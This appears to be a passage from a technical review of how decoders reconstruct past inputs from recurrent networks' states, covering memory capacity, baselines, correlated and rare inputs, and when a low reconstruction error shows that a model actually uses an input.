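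The last stage of training adjusts all the weights together on the task, after which the memory "will not be an autoencoder anymore", as Carta and colleagues put it. Bacciu and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee of what the memory retains under ordinary training. Starting from an autoencoder improved the prediction of the next notes in four collections of music by between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points. But the final model no longer has a valid decoder, so anyone who wants to read its memory has to train a new one on the frozen network.

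### Encoding the previous state along with the input

Nota and colleagues built the same backward step into a nonlinear model for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Write $X_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$. The encoder compresses $X_t$ and the previous state $Z_{t-1}$ into a new state $Z_t$, and a decoder $g$ has to return both:

$$g(Z_t) = (X_t, Z_{t-1})$$

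They prove that if some function $g$ does this exactly at every step, the state contains everything in the history that bears on what comes next:

$$\Pr(X_{t+1}, Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) = \Pr(X_{t+1}, Z_{t+1} \mid X_0, Z_0, \dots, X_t, Z_t)$$

The proof is by induction. $Z_t$ determines $X_t$ and $Z_{t-1}$ through $g$, so adding them to the condition on the left changes nothing. $Z_{t-1}$ determines $X_{t-1}$ and $Z_{t-2}$ in the same way, and repeating this step back to the start adds the entire history to the condition.

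The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a belief can also contain everything that matters for the future. A state of fixed size can meet the condition only approximately over long histories.

In training, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each component of the state and draws $Z_t$ from that distribution, which is the approach of a variational autoencoder. The objective to maximise is

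$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(X_t, Z_{t-1} \mid Z_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(Z_t \mid X_t, Z_{t-1}) \,\Vert\, p(Z_t)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises states that deviate from an expected distribution $p$. In the final system, further terms of this kind draw together states that follow from the same earlier state and states that correspond to the same camera image. The term for states that follow from the same earlier state also serves as a model that predicts the next state.

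Recurrent networks usually learn by backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network over the sequence and passes error signals back through every step, where they tend to vanish or explode. Nota and colleagues avoid this by treating $Z_{t-1}$ as fixed data. Each update involves only one transition and trains the encoder to store a little more of $Z_{t-1}$ in $Z_t$. They then recompute $Z_t$ and save it as the target for the next time step, so information moves forward through the sequence over successive updates. They found in preliminary experiments that this works but leave a rigorous demonstration to future work. *How Auto-Encoders Could Provide Credit Assignment in Deep Networks via Target Propagation* (Bengio, 2014) had already proposed reconstruction as a local substitute for long chains of backpropagation and sketched an extension to recurrent networks.

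The reconstruction error on $Z_{t-1}$ can be misleading because the model produces that target itself. A state that never changed would be easy to reconstruct but would contain no information about the inputs. Requiring the model to reconstruct $X_t$ as well rules out this extreme, but if $Z_{t-1}$ has already lost the image from ten steps earlier, $Z_t$ can still reproduce $Z_{t-1}$ exactly without recovering that image. The informative test is to unroll the decoder all the way and compare the resulting images with the originals.

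Each call to the decoder adds some error, and the errors compound over 30 calls. Nota and colleagues therefore made the decoder return $Z_{t-2}$, $Z_{t-4}$, $Z_{t-8}$, $Z_{t-16}$ and $Z_{t-32}$ as well. With these jumps, a decoder can reach the state 21 steps back in three calls (16, 4 and 1). The encoder also receives several earlier states, so the agent has to carry more than one vector of 512 numbers from step to step.

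Given states generated by the next-state model, the decoder that had accurately reconstructed the robot vacuum's docking runs also produced realistic frames of runs that never happened. Realistic frames are therefore evidence of memory only if they match the real episodes.

The baseline used the same learning algorithm with an ordinary image network and was described as having no recurrent state. It learned to dock about as quickly and as well. The published comparison is a single simulated run, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not quantified the uncertainty, but it gives no reason to think that docking required memory. A robot that can see its dock can presumably steer by the current image, which $Z_t$ also encodes. The policy may have relied on that part of the state and ignored the rest, so the reconstructed frames don't show which information it used.

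### Reconstruction as an additional loss

A less demanding method keeps an ordinary recurrent model and adds a second term to its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction counts relative to the task, so it affects how much we can learn about the task from a low reconstruction error.

In *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018) chose a random point in each sequence and trained a decoder to reconstruct a stretch of input from before it. The decoder started from the LSTM's state at that point and received the first element of the stretch. In a second version, it predicted the stretch that followed the point. They trained the network on the decoder's loss alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data), then on the sum of that loss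 and the main task's loss, equivalent to $\lambda = 1$. The tests included digits in normal pixel order, digits with their pixels in a fixed shuffled order, and small photographs (CIFAR10). In some runs, error signals reached back only 300 steps.

| Test accuracy (%) | Digits | Shuffled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 300 steps | 11.3 | 88.8 | 49.0 |
| With reconstruction, 300 steps | 96.4 | 92.8 | 65.9 |
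| With prediction, 300 steps | 95.4 | 92.5 | 64.7 |
| LSTM, all steps | 98.3 | 89.4 | 58.8 |
| With reconstruction, all steps | 98.4 | 95.2 | 72.2 |
| With prediction, all steps | 98.0 | 92.8 | 67.6 |

The jump from 11.3% to 96.4% is fairly good evidence that the classifier used inputs from the distant past. The last 300 pixels cover only the bottom eleven of the image's 28 rows, and it is hard to see how a network could reach 96% from those. But the result doesn't show which earlier pixels mattered, and it isn't specific to reconstruction, since predicting later pixels helped almost as much. The gains with full backpropagation are harder to interpret, because Trinh and colleagues also credit the additional losses with easier optimisation and less overfitting, and neither requires the classifier to use the rebuilt pixels.

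*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the combined loss. It trains networks to imitate textbook algorithms such as sorting and graph search step by step. Besides predicting the algorithm's next state, the network has to rebuild the current state, but no earlier ones, from the current state's encoding, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Average accuracy over 30 algorithms rose from 83.63% to 87.11%. A version that hides part of the current state and rebuilds the hidden part, with $\lambda = 1$, reached 88.41%, though this figure takes the best of several hiding rates.

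Reconstruction may also have contributed less to the average gains than it appears. Huang and colleagues redesigned the encoder at the same time, and adding the reconstruction loss to the old encoder brought only marginal gains on some of the tasks. They also varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 and describe the results on graph problems as stable throughout. Some of the largest improvements were on graph problems, so the new encoder probably accounts for most of those gains.

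What a low reconstruction error shows also depends on the decoder's inputs. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), the decoder reconstructs the current observations from a vector that the policy reads and the agent also stores in an external memory, so whatever the decoder recovers was at least available to the policy. In *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2025), an LSTM compresses a drone planner's inputs into a short code, but the decoder receives the LSTM's hidden and cell states as well as the code. A low error therefore doesn't establish that the code alone is sufficient for reconstruction, which would matter if the planner read only the code.

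An additional loss can also directly train a model to use its recurrent state. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) does this for hybrid language models by adding a second next-word prediction loss with attention to the preceding context blocked, so that the context can influence the answer only through the recurrent layers. This trains the state to support correct answers, whether or not the text can be reconstructed from it. The model may go back to relying on attention in normal operation, when it is available again.

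### Predicting the future instead

Training a model to reconstruct its past inputs encourages it to retain all of them. The opposite approach is to retain only what helps predict the future. *Predictive-State Decoders* (2017) took this approach by training recurrent states to predict future observations, on the grounds that the task's own loss guides the state only indirectly.

In June 2026, *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) turned the principle into a complete training method, Supervised Memory Training. A transformer reads the past and compresses it into a memory $m_t$. From $m_t$ and the inputs that follow, a decoder must predict the future outputs. The recurrent network then learns single steps, from $m_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ to $m_{t+1}$, with the transformer's memories as the correct answers. Three losses enter the total:

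$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{dec}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} + \lambda_{\text{dyn}} \lVert f(m_t, x_{t+1}) - m_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{unif}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}}$$

The first measures errors about the future, and the second measures errors in the one-step update. The third spreads the memories apart so that they don't all become alike. As with the docking robot, training never unrolls the recurrent network, but here the influence runs in the opposite direction, from later steps to earlier ones. Even when the decoder looked only one step ahead, the method could learn to retain an item over a long stretch, because each update passed the need for that item one step further back.

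The resulting memories depend heavily on the task. When the memory consists of only two numbers, it can be plotted. In a task where the model had to retrieve one marked item from a long sequence, many histories ended at a few points, with one point for not having found the item yet, one for the item coming next, and one for each value the item could take. In a copying task, the memories formed a branching tree with a separate place for every possible string. A decoder for past inputs should therefore fail on nearly everything in the retrieval task and succeed in the copying task, although the training method is the same. Its failures would be as informative as its successes, since they would show what the model can forget and still do the task.

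The paper describes such a memory as retaining what prediction needs "and nothing more", but the losses don't strictly enforce this. Missing information raises the prediction loss, but no loss penalizes extra information as long as it fits and the recurrent network can update it. The third loss may even encourage extra information, because it separates memories whether or not their futures differ. Without that loss, the recurrent network performed just as well, though the memories were closer together. Recovering an input from this kind of memory with a decoder is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the input than recovering it from an autoencoder, but it isn't conclusive.

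*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) measured how much reward recurrent agents earned and how well a probe could read their environment's hidden state. When one observation in ten revealed that state, agents trained on reward alone earned 0.90 and had a probe score of 0.38. Training them to predict the observation as well raised these figures to 0.93 and 0.47. Most of the extra information the probe could read thus made little difference to reward in familiar conditions. In conditions unlike those of training, however, the added prediction task raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80, with a wide spread between runs, so information that seems to add little in one setting may help in another.

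Some systems combine reconstruction with other training tasks. *When Less is More* (2026) describes text compressors that must rebuild the first part of a text from a fixed number of memory vectors and also predict how the text continues. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) adds a reconstruction task because other training questions do too little to make its compressor keep fine detail. Neither memory is recurrent, but any fixed-size memory involves the same choice of training aims.

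### Decoding states into pictures

A decoder can also turn a state into a picture of the environment, including parts or stages of it that the model never received as input. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested this with Conway's Game of Life, in which rules turn one grid of live and dead cells into the next. Their recurrent network received the first grid and had to output a later one, for example the fourth. They trained the decoder on only the network's last state, then applied it to the states in between to see whether it would produce the second and third grids.

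The result depended strongly on an additional loss that trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first grid. With this loss, the intermediate pictures scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 usually means that every intermediate picture matches a different true grid in at least 95% of cells. Without it, they scored 0.56. All the networks in this comparison had reached 99% training accuracy on the final grid, so networks that did the task about equally well differed widely in how legible their states were. The networks with the lower score may still have represented the intermediate grids, but in a form the decoder couldn't draw.

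Changing only the decoder can make a similar difference. Wichers and colleagues also trained the decoder to produce pictures that a second network could not distinguish from real grids, without changing the recurrent network's weights. For networks with two steps to cover three steps of the game, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.71, although the states being decoded were the same.

In 15 networks, the second grid became accurate on average 5,533 training steps before the fourth, and the third 2,773 steps before the fourth, although training did not require either. Wichers and colleagues think the network learns these grids first because it needs them for the fourth. The order fits that explanation, but they did not test whether altering an intermediate state would change the final grid to match. The method also failed on a larger network trained on chess.

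*Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a game-playing agent that saw only part of the screen. After the agent had finished learning, a decoder was trained to reconstruct the whole screen from the agent's memory and current observation, and it did so fairly well. The hidden part was never an input, so either the agent's memory helped to infer it or the decoder filled it in using patterns it had learned from typical screens. A second decoder given only the current observation would help to distinguish these explanations.

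### Claims that reconstructions explain decisions

Most of these designs are proposed as ways to improve memory or make training easier. A few papers also present reconstruction as an explanation of a network's decisions, but they base this on what the network reconstructs or on the memory behind the reconstruction, not on the size of the error.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) makes the most explicit argument. Its classifier uses stored prototypes to refine its encoding of an input, then uses the refined encoding both to classify the input and to rebuild it. The paper argues that prototypes that contribute strongly to this encoding are likely to be relevant to the input and therefore give valid explanations. The weak step is assuming that a prototype relevant to the input is also relevant to the decision. A prototype may contribute a great deal to the encoding because it helps rebuild the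 background, yet have no effect on the class.

*Opening the Black Box* (2024) proposes to retrace a feedforward network's decision-making by rebuilding the input image from each layer in turn. Its evidence is a set of pictures in which features of the image survive or change at deeper layers. The pictures show what each layer preserves, but a layer can preserve a feature that doesn't affect the output.

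The closest case to a recurrent model is *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), which applied an autoencoder to the first hidden layer of LSTMs that predict types of cancer from patients' features. This was meant to show which inputs had led to the layer's activity, and the study used the autoencoder's projections to examine misclassified patients. It searched many autoencoder configurations for ones that would give a decision-maker meaningful results about how features relate to cancer types. An autoencoder selected this way will tend to show relationships that look sensible, whether or not the LSTM's predictions depend on them.

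## Scoring the errors: baselines, correlated inputs and rare inputs

Whether a mean squared error of 0.05 is good depends on the variance of the input. If the variance is 5, the decoder has recovered almost all of the input, but if it is 0.05, always predicting the average would do just as well. Accuracy also depends on how the inputs are distributed. When nine inputs out of ten are blank, a decoder that always answers "blank" is right 90% of the time without using the model's state.

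Dividing by the variance of the target puts errors on a common scale:

$$\mathrm{NMSE}_k = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_k}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

This normalised error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a decoder that does no better than predicting the average. On fresh data it can exceed 1, which usually means the decoder has overfitted.

### The memory function and memory capacity

Research on linear recurrent networks turned the normalised error into a measure of memory. White, Lee and Sompolinsky, in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, studied a network of $N$ units that receives one number $x_t$ per step, with noise $z_t$:

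$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + v\,x_t + z_t$$

The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated over time. For each lag, a linear decoder forms the weighted sum of the units that minimises the squared error. The memory function is the average product of the true and the rebuilt input:

$$m(k) = \langle x_{t-k}\,\hat{x}_{t-k} \rangle$$

For the best linear decoder, $\langle \hat{x}_{t-k}^2 \rangle$ also equals $m(k)$, so the squared error is $1 - 2m(k) + m(k) = 1 - m(k)$. The memory function is therefore 1 minus the normalised error, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction at lag $k$ and 0 for none. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) define it this way in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, and the definition also suits nonlinear networks and correlated inputs.

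The sum of $m(k)$ over all lags is the memory capacity, which Jaeger introduced in 2002. Without noise, it follows from a short calculation. An input leaves the trace $p_k = W^k v$ in the state after $k$ steps, and the states have the covariance matrix $C = \sum_k p_k p_k^{\top}$. The memory function is $m(k) = p_k^{\top} C^{-1} p_k$, so

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} m(k) = \mathrm{Tr}\Big(C^{-1} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} p_k p_k^{\top}\Big) = \mathrm{Tr}(I) = N$$

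A network has a limited total to spread over the lags, and noise lowers it. A network that passes each input along a chain of $N$ units recovers the last $N$ inputs perfectly and nothing older, while another of the same size might recover twice as many inputs half as well. The curve $m(k)$ is more informative than its sum because it shows which inputs a network retains.

Gonon and colleagues prove that $N$ is also the upper limit on memory capacity for nonlinear recurrent networks, provided that the inputs are independent, the decoder is linear and the covariance matrix of the states is invertible. Networks can fall well short of this limit. *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity* (2025) reports that, in simulations of noisy nonlinear networks with 1,000 units, capacity grew more and more slowly as the decoder read from more units.

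Restricting the decoder to linear functions can greatly lower the measured memory capacity. Suppose the state is a single number, $h_t = h_{t-1}/3 + x_t$, and each input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds. A linear decoder gets $m(0) = 0.89$, $m(1) = 0.10$ and almost nothing for older inputs, for a total of 1. But the inputs before the latest one together contribute at most one half to the state, so the sign of $h_t$ gives the latest input. Subtracting that input and multiplying by 3 gives the previous state. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, repeating these steps recovers about the last fifteen inputs. A low memory capacity therefore shows that a linear decoder can't recover the past inputs, but the state may still contain them.

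For Gaussian inputs, *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) converts the correlation $\rho$ between the true and reconstructed input into $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits of information. With the best linear decoder, $\rho^2 = m(k)$, so raising $m(k)$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much information as raising it from 0 to 0.9, although the increase in $m(k)$ is only a tenth as large.

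Researchers have often measured memory capacity wrongly even in linear networks, where theory gives the right answer. *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2023) shows that, for a network of $N$ units, the usual estimate from $T$ time steps is too high by roughly $N/(T-k)$ at each long lag $k$. The excess at each lag is small, but for 100 units, 1,000 steps and lags up to 500, the total adds about 70 to a true capacity of 100. Other numerical problems make the estimate too low. According to Ballarin and colleagues, a linear network with random weights almost surely has the maximum capacity, $N$, yet a series of papers tuned the design of linear networks to raise it.

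That maximum may be of little practical value. White and colleagues found that a decoder needs exponentially large weights to reach it in large networks with random Gaussian weights, and they call such capacity unusable. The layers that read a real model's state have weights of ordinary size and compute with rounded numbers, so they presumably couldn't use that capacity either.

### Four baselines

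Guessing the average is only the weakest competitor for a decoder. Any other baseline can take its place in the same kind of score:

$$S_k = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the state}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

When the baseline is the average, $S_k$ is the memory function. Four baselines are particularly useful:

| Baseline | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| The average or the commonest value | Inputs that hardly vary |
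| A decoder given only the current input | What the present reveals about the past |
| A decoder on an untrained network's states | Memory that comes with the architecture |
| A decoder on shuffled states | The decoder's own knowledge, and overfitting |

The competing decoders need the same size, training data and training time as the decoder under test. They must also receive the preceding tokens of a text if that decoder does.

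For the second baseline, a decoder that receives only the current input should be compared with one that also receives the state. Comparing it with a decoder that receives only the state can be badly misleading, as an example below shows.

An untrained network is a strong baseline for reconstructing past inputs. The result on random linear networks is the extreme case, but Carta and colleagues also point to earlier work on recurrent networks with random weights, in which histories with the same recent inputs produced similar states. Accurate reconstruction of the last few inputs therefore isn't evidence that training taught the network to keep them. The memory may still be useful even if the trained network does no better than the untrained one. In reservoir computing, for example, researchers leave the recurrent weights random and train only the output layer, which relies entirely on this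 untrained memory.

Shuffling the states means pairing each state with the inputs of a different sequence and retraining the decoder. The number of units and test cases stays the same, so the shuffled score includes the upward bias that Ballarin and colleagues describe. As with the split into training and test data, exchanging whole sequences is safer than exchanging single time steps.

### Inputs that resemble each other

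Take two inputs $u$ and $v$, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The state holds $u$ and nothing else. The best linear estimate of $v$ is $0.9u$, with an error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v - 0.9u)^2\big] = 1 - 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19$$

The decoder thus recovers 81% of the variance of an input the network never stored separately. By the definitions used here, the state carries information about $v$, but only because it carries information about $u$. If $u$ is the current input, a decoder given only the current input also has an error of 0.19, so $S_k$ falls from 0.81 to 0.

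The effect grows over a long sequence. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, $0.9^2$ with the one before that, and so on. A state that holds only the current input then has $m(k) = 0.81^k$ and a memory capacity of about 5.3. If the inputs were independent, the limit for this single-number state would be 1. Gonon and colleagues derive a limit for correlated inputs, which depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated at every distance. In this example that limit is 19, so it hardly constrains the memory capacity.

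The same state also scores $0.81^k$ on the input $k$ steps in the *future*. Gonon and colleagues call the sum of these scores the forecasting capacity and prove that it is zero for independent inputs, since the state depends only on inputs the network has already received. A decoder can recover future inputs from the state only through regularities in the sequence.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares, of which an agent could see only 9 by 11 at a time. Linear decoders could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future from the 512 numbers in its recurrent state. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret these spans as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

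A simpler explanation is that the state holds the agent's current position. An agent near the eastern edge was probably somewhere in the east 50 steps ago and will probably be there 50 steps later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had trained most of these agents to report their current position as an additional task, and without that training the decoders did no better than chance. Their chance baseline was the average distance an agent moves per time step, which does not account for what the current position reveals about past and future ones. A better baseline would be a decoder given the agent's true coordinates and perhaps its direction of travel. If adding the recurrent state did not improve that decoder's predictions, the result would be evidence that the state holds the agent's current position, but not that it holds a memory of the route or a plan.

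The agent may still be planning, because, unlike a network that only receives inputs, it helps determine its own future positions. The decoders also passed some checks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained them on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter, and they varied the number of arenas to rule out dependence on any one arena's layout.

### What training keeps when inputs are correlated

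Strong correlation between inputs raises the raw scores, and it also gives a network less reason to store the past. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out this second effect exactly. Their network reads a sequence and produces one output at the end. In the simplest case, a single number $b$ sets its memory: an input at lag $k$ reaches the output with a weight proportional to $b^k$. Write $s_0$ and $s_1$ for the correlations of the correct output with the current and the previous input, and $r$ for the correlation between those two inputs. If $s_0$ is positive and the weights start out small, they proved, $b$ grows above zero if and only if

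$$\frac{s_1}{s_0} > r$$

Memory helps only if the task's dependence on the previous input exceeds what the current input already reveals about it. Fokam and colleagues report that this threshold also held on nineteen real series, including weather, finance and brain recordings.

In one set of simulations, the left side was 0.6. With uncorrelated inputs, $b$ settled at 0.6. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring inputs, it settled at 0.41. With a correlation of 0.6, the network first developed some memory and then lost all of it. The final state contained only the current input, but a decoder would still recover 36% of the variance of the previous one.

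At a correlation of 0.9, $b$ settled at $-0.5$. The network had become a detector of change, whose state is roughly the current input minus half the previous one, with smaller terms for older inputs. The formulas above give the scores of the best linear decoders for the previous input:

| The decoder receives | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| State only | 0.61 |
| Current input only | 0.81 |
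| State and current input | 0.95 |

Giving the decoder the state as well as the current input removes three quarters of the error that remains with the current input alone, even though the state by itself predicts the previous input less accurately than the current input does. The state helps because subtracting the current input from it exposes the older terms. Comparing only the separate scores for the state and the current input would miss this contribution.

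The finding that memory switches off applies to networks with one hidden dimension for the task. When Fokam and colleagues added a second and raised the correlation to between 0.7 and 0.9, in all hundred networks one dimension passed on the current input and the other kept a memory with $b = 0.6$. Larger networks may retain correlated inputs that a minimal one would drop, and the theory covers only linear networks. The theory still gives good reason to distrust high scores on inputs whose neighbouring values are nearly the same, such as video or sensor readings.

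### Rare inputs and the decoder's own knowledge

A strong decoder uses both the state and what it has learned about which inputs are likely. This helps it reconstruct common inputs when the state is missing information, but biases it against the correct answer when the input is rare.

Suppose the state contains equally strong evidence for two words. In each case, the evidence is 100 times as likely if the word was present as if it was absent. The first word fills half of all positions of its kind, so a well-trained decoder gives it a probability of 99%. The second fills one position in 10,000, so the same evidence raises its probability to only about 1%, and the decoder will usually name something else. Judging by accuracy alone, we would conclude that the state kept the first word and lost the second, even though the evidence for both was equally strong.

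The gain in log probability over a decoder without the state gives a different result:

$$G = \log_2 q(x_{t-k} \mid h_t) - \log_2 q_0(x_{t-k})$$

Here $q$ is the probability from the decoder with the state, and $q_0$ is the probability from the decoder without it. The gain is about 1 bit for the common word and 6.6 bits for the rare one, so the state contributed much more to reconstructing the rare word, even though the decoder got that word wrong.

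The omission rates that Hossain and colleagues found for numbers in Mamba can't distinguish a missing trace from one too weak to outweigh the decoder's prior. The gain $G$ could, but only if the decoder's probabilities are reliable, which is hardest to check for the rarest items.

Grouping the scores by token frequency is a simpler precaution. An average over all tokens mostly reflects the common ones, so a decoder could fail to recover every name and number in a text and still have high overall accuracy.

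### High errors in anomaly detection

Engineers have also long used reconstruction errors to find abnormal inputs. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors the compressed-air units of metro trains in Porto. One LSTM compresses the sensor readings from each compressor cycle, and a second rebuilds them. Because both are trained on normal operation, they tend to reconstruct abnormal readings badly. The system flags a cycle when its error exceeds the upper quartile of the errors by more than three times the interquartile range, and it treats only a run of flagged cycles as a failure.

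In such a system, a high error indicates an unusual input and triggers the alarm. The readings that the network reconstructs worst may therefore have the most influence on the outcome, so a high error does not show that the model ignored the input. Because the error does not identify the cause, Gama and colleagues train a second model, which learns readable rules that predict the error from the sensor readings and so point to the component at fault.

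Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, tested whether the errors on individual inputs identify the cause without a second model, using autoencoders without recurrence. They compared maps of the error on each input with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the total error back through the network and divides it among the inputs. A third method, SHAP, changes the inputs many times and measures the effect on the output.

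Kobayashi and colleagues first tested the methods on database logs with 21 features per entry. They altered one feature so that the total error rose, then checked whether each method ranked that feature near the top. Error maps did well when the altered value was zero or random. They did poorly when the value was chosen to keep the altered feature easy to reconstruct while raising the errors on the other features. Relevance propagation and SHAP did well in all three conditions, and relevance propagation was three to four orders of magnitude faster. The third condition is artificial, but it shows that the input responsible for a high total error can have a low error itself.

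The second test, on photographs of damaged objects, gave a much less clear result. The score was average precision, which measures how well a map picks out the damaged pixels. Relevance propagation scored 0.328 overall and error maps 0.298, with each ahead on five of the ten types of damage. The overall lead comes from misplaced transistors, where relevance propagation scored 0.888 and error maps 0.494. Averaged over the other nine types, error maps were slightly ahead, at 0.278 against 0.264. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that average precision understates their method's performance on hazelnuts, where it highlights pixels next to the damage while the error maps highlight the edges of the nut.

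## When a low reconstruction error is evidence of use

The usual argument for treating a low reconstruction error as a sign of use starts from the fact that the state has a fixed size and every update can overwrite part of it. An input from fifty steps ago is therefore recoverable only if all fifty updates preserved it. The weights that control those updates are trained only to reduce the loss, so if keeping the input had not reduced the loss, more helpful information would have replaced it. An input that a decoder can still reconstruct has thus probably helped the model with its task.

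The argument rests on three premises: capacity is scarce, the task influences what the state retains, and little else does. Together, they would make a low error rare for inputs the model doesn't use. A low error is evidence of use only if it is less common among unused inputs than among used ones. Each premise holds only in some networks, and a few small invented examples show what happens when one fails.

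### Scarce capacity

Suppose a state has two cells. One holds an input $u$, the other holds an independent input $v$, and the output is computed only from the cell with $u$. A decoder can reconstruct both inputs perfectly, but changing $v$ never changes the output.

Training would not remove $v$ either. It adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss, and the weights that write $v$ to the cell have no effect while the output doesn't depend on the cell. Training wouldn't create that dependence, since $v$ is unrelated to the right answer. So the copy of $v$ stays where the initial weights put it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink the copy, but a decoder can scale it back up unless it is so small that rounding errors obscure it.

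The linear networks that Fokam and colleagues analysed show when training does remove unneeded memory. For each independent part of the task, their loss contains the term

$$\frac{(ac)^2}{2} \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \sum_{l=0}^{T-1} r_{|k-l|}\, b^{k+l}$$

Here $a$ is the weight that writes the input into the state, $b$ is the weight that carries the state forward one step, $c$ is the output weight, $T$ is the length of the sequence, and $r_{|k-l|}$ is the correlation between the inputs at lags $k$ and $l$. With uncorrelated inputs, the sum grows as $b$ rises from zero. Memory that the task doesn't need adds noise to the output, and training reduces it. But the whole term is multiplied by $c^2$, so if the output doesn't read a part of the state, that part can hold the past without adding noise to the output, as is the case for $v$.

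Trained networks also keep information they have no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe on this network's final state distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from both networks' pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 62.9% and 63.9%, respectively, so the gap between the networks remained small.

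This experiment is weak because every training sentence had the same tense, so the network had no chance to learn to discard differences in tense. A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids the problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained a "c" somewhere later. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they reduced the state from 600 units to 10, task accuracy stayed about the same while the probe's accuracy fell. A smaller state gives the probe fewer numbers to work with, which may explain part of the drop. But the premise of scarce capacity also predicts a drop, because a network with less room should keep less information that is irrelevant to its task.

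Many modern recurrent states have spare capacity. The Mamba model that failed to reproduce 256 random numerals had a state of over 700,000 numbers, far more than those numerals required. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of spare capacity in Mamba-2. They trained a 370M-parameter model on 512-token texts and tested its intermediate versions on finding a five-digit number in a longer text. As training went on, the model got better at this within 512 tokens and worse beyond that length. Early in training it discarded information about old tokens, but it later stopped doing so because 512-token texts never filled its state.

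For each of several model sizes, Chen and colleagues then looked for the shortest training texts that taught the model to forget. The required length grew linearly, by about 5,000 tokens for each million numbers in the state. By this rule, the smallest official Mamba-2 model, whose state has about 4.7 million numbers, would need texts of about 20,000 tokens, but it was originally trained on texts of 8,000. In such a model, information about an early token can remain in the state through thousands of updates without having been selected for any use.

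The model may still use the surplus tokens. Chen and colleagues improved the model's predictions on long texts by forcing it to forget, so the old tokens had been making those predictions worse. This contradicts the survival argument's assumption that whatever the model kept was helpful.

### Pressure from the task

A recurrent model's state need not preserve individual inputs, even when the task depends on all of them. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds. The state is their running product, $s_t = s_{t-1} x_t$ with $s_0 = 1$, and the output is $s_{20}$. Changing the sign of any one of the twenty inputs changes the sign of the output, so the model uses them all. But a decoder that receives only $s_{20}$ does no better than chance at reconstructing any one input, because both of its values are equally likely given the final product. The decoder can't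 reconstruct the previous state $s_{19}$ either, unless it also receives the current input $x_{20}$. It can then reconstruct $s_{19}$ exactly, since $s_{19} = s_{20} x_{20}$.

A running sum gives a milder version. If the state is the total $S$ of 100 such inputs, the best estimate of each input is $S/100$, and the error is

$$1 - \frac{1}{100} = 0.99$$

on a scale where guessing the average gives 1. No decoder can improve on this, however large, because the total contains nothing that would distinguish one input from another.

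These examples matter for low errors too, because researchers often compare errors across inputs. If the product network had a spare cell that stored a value $v$ the network never read, a decoder would reconstruct $v$ perfectly and the twenty decisive inputs no better than chance. Ranking the inputs by reconstruction error would then reverse their order of importance. Mismatches in real networks are less extreme. For example, the letter networks of Koppula and colleagues retained "q" well but predicted it badly.

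A low reconstruction error also doesn't show when the agent uses the information. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* tested agents in a T-shaped maze, where the first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor 50 or 100 steps long. A successful agent has to remember this observation until it reaches the crossroads, but the best move in the corridor is always to go on, wherever the treasure is. If a decoder recovers the treasure's location halfway along, the agent will use that information at the crossroads, but it doesn't determine the current move.

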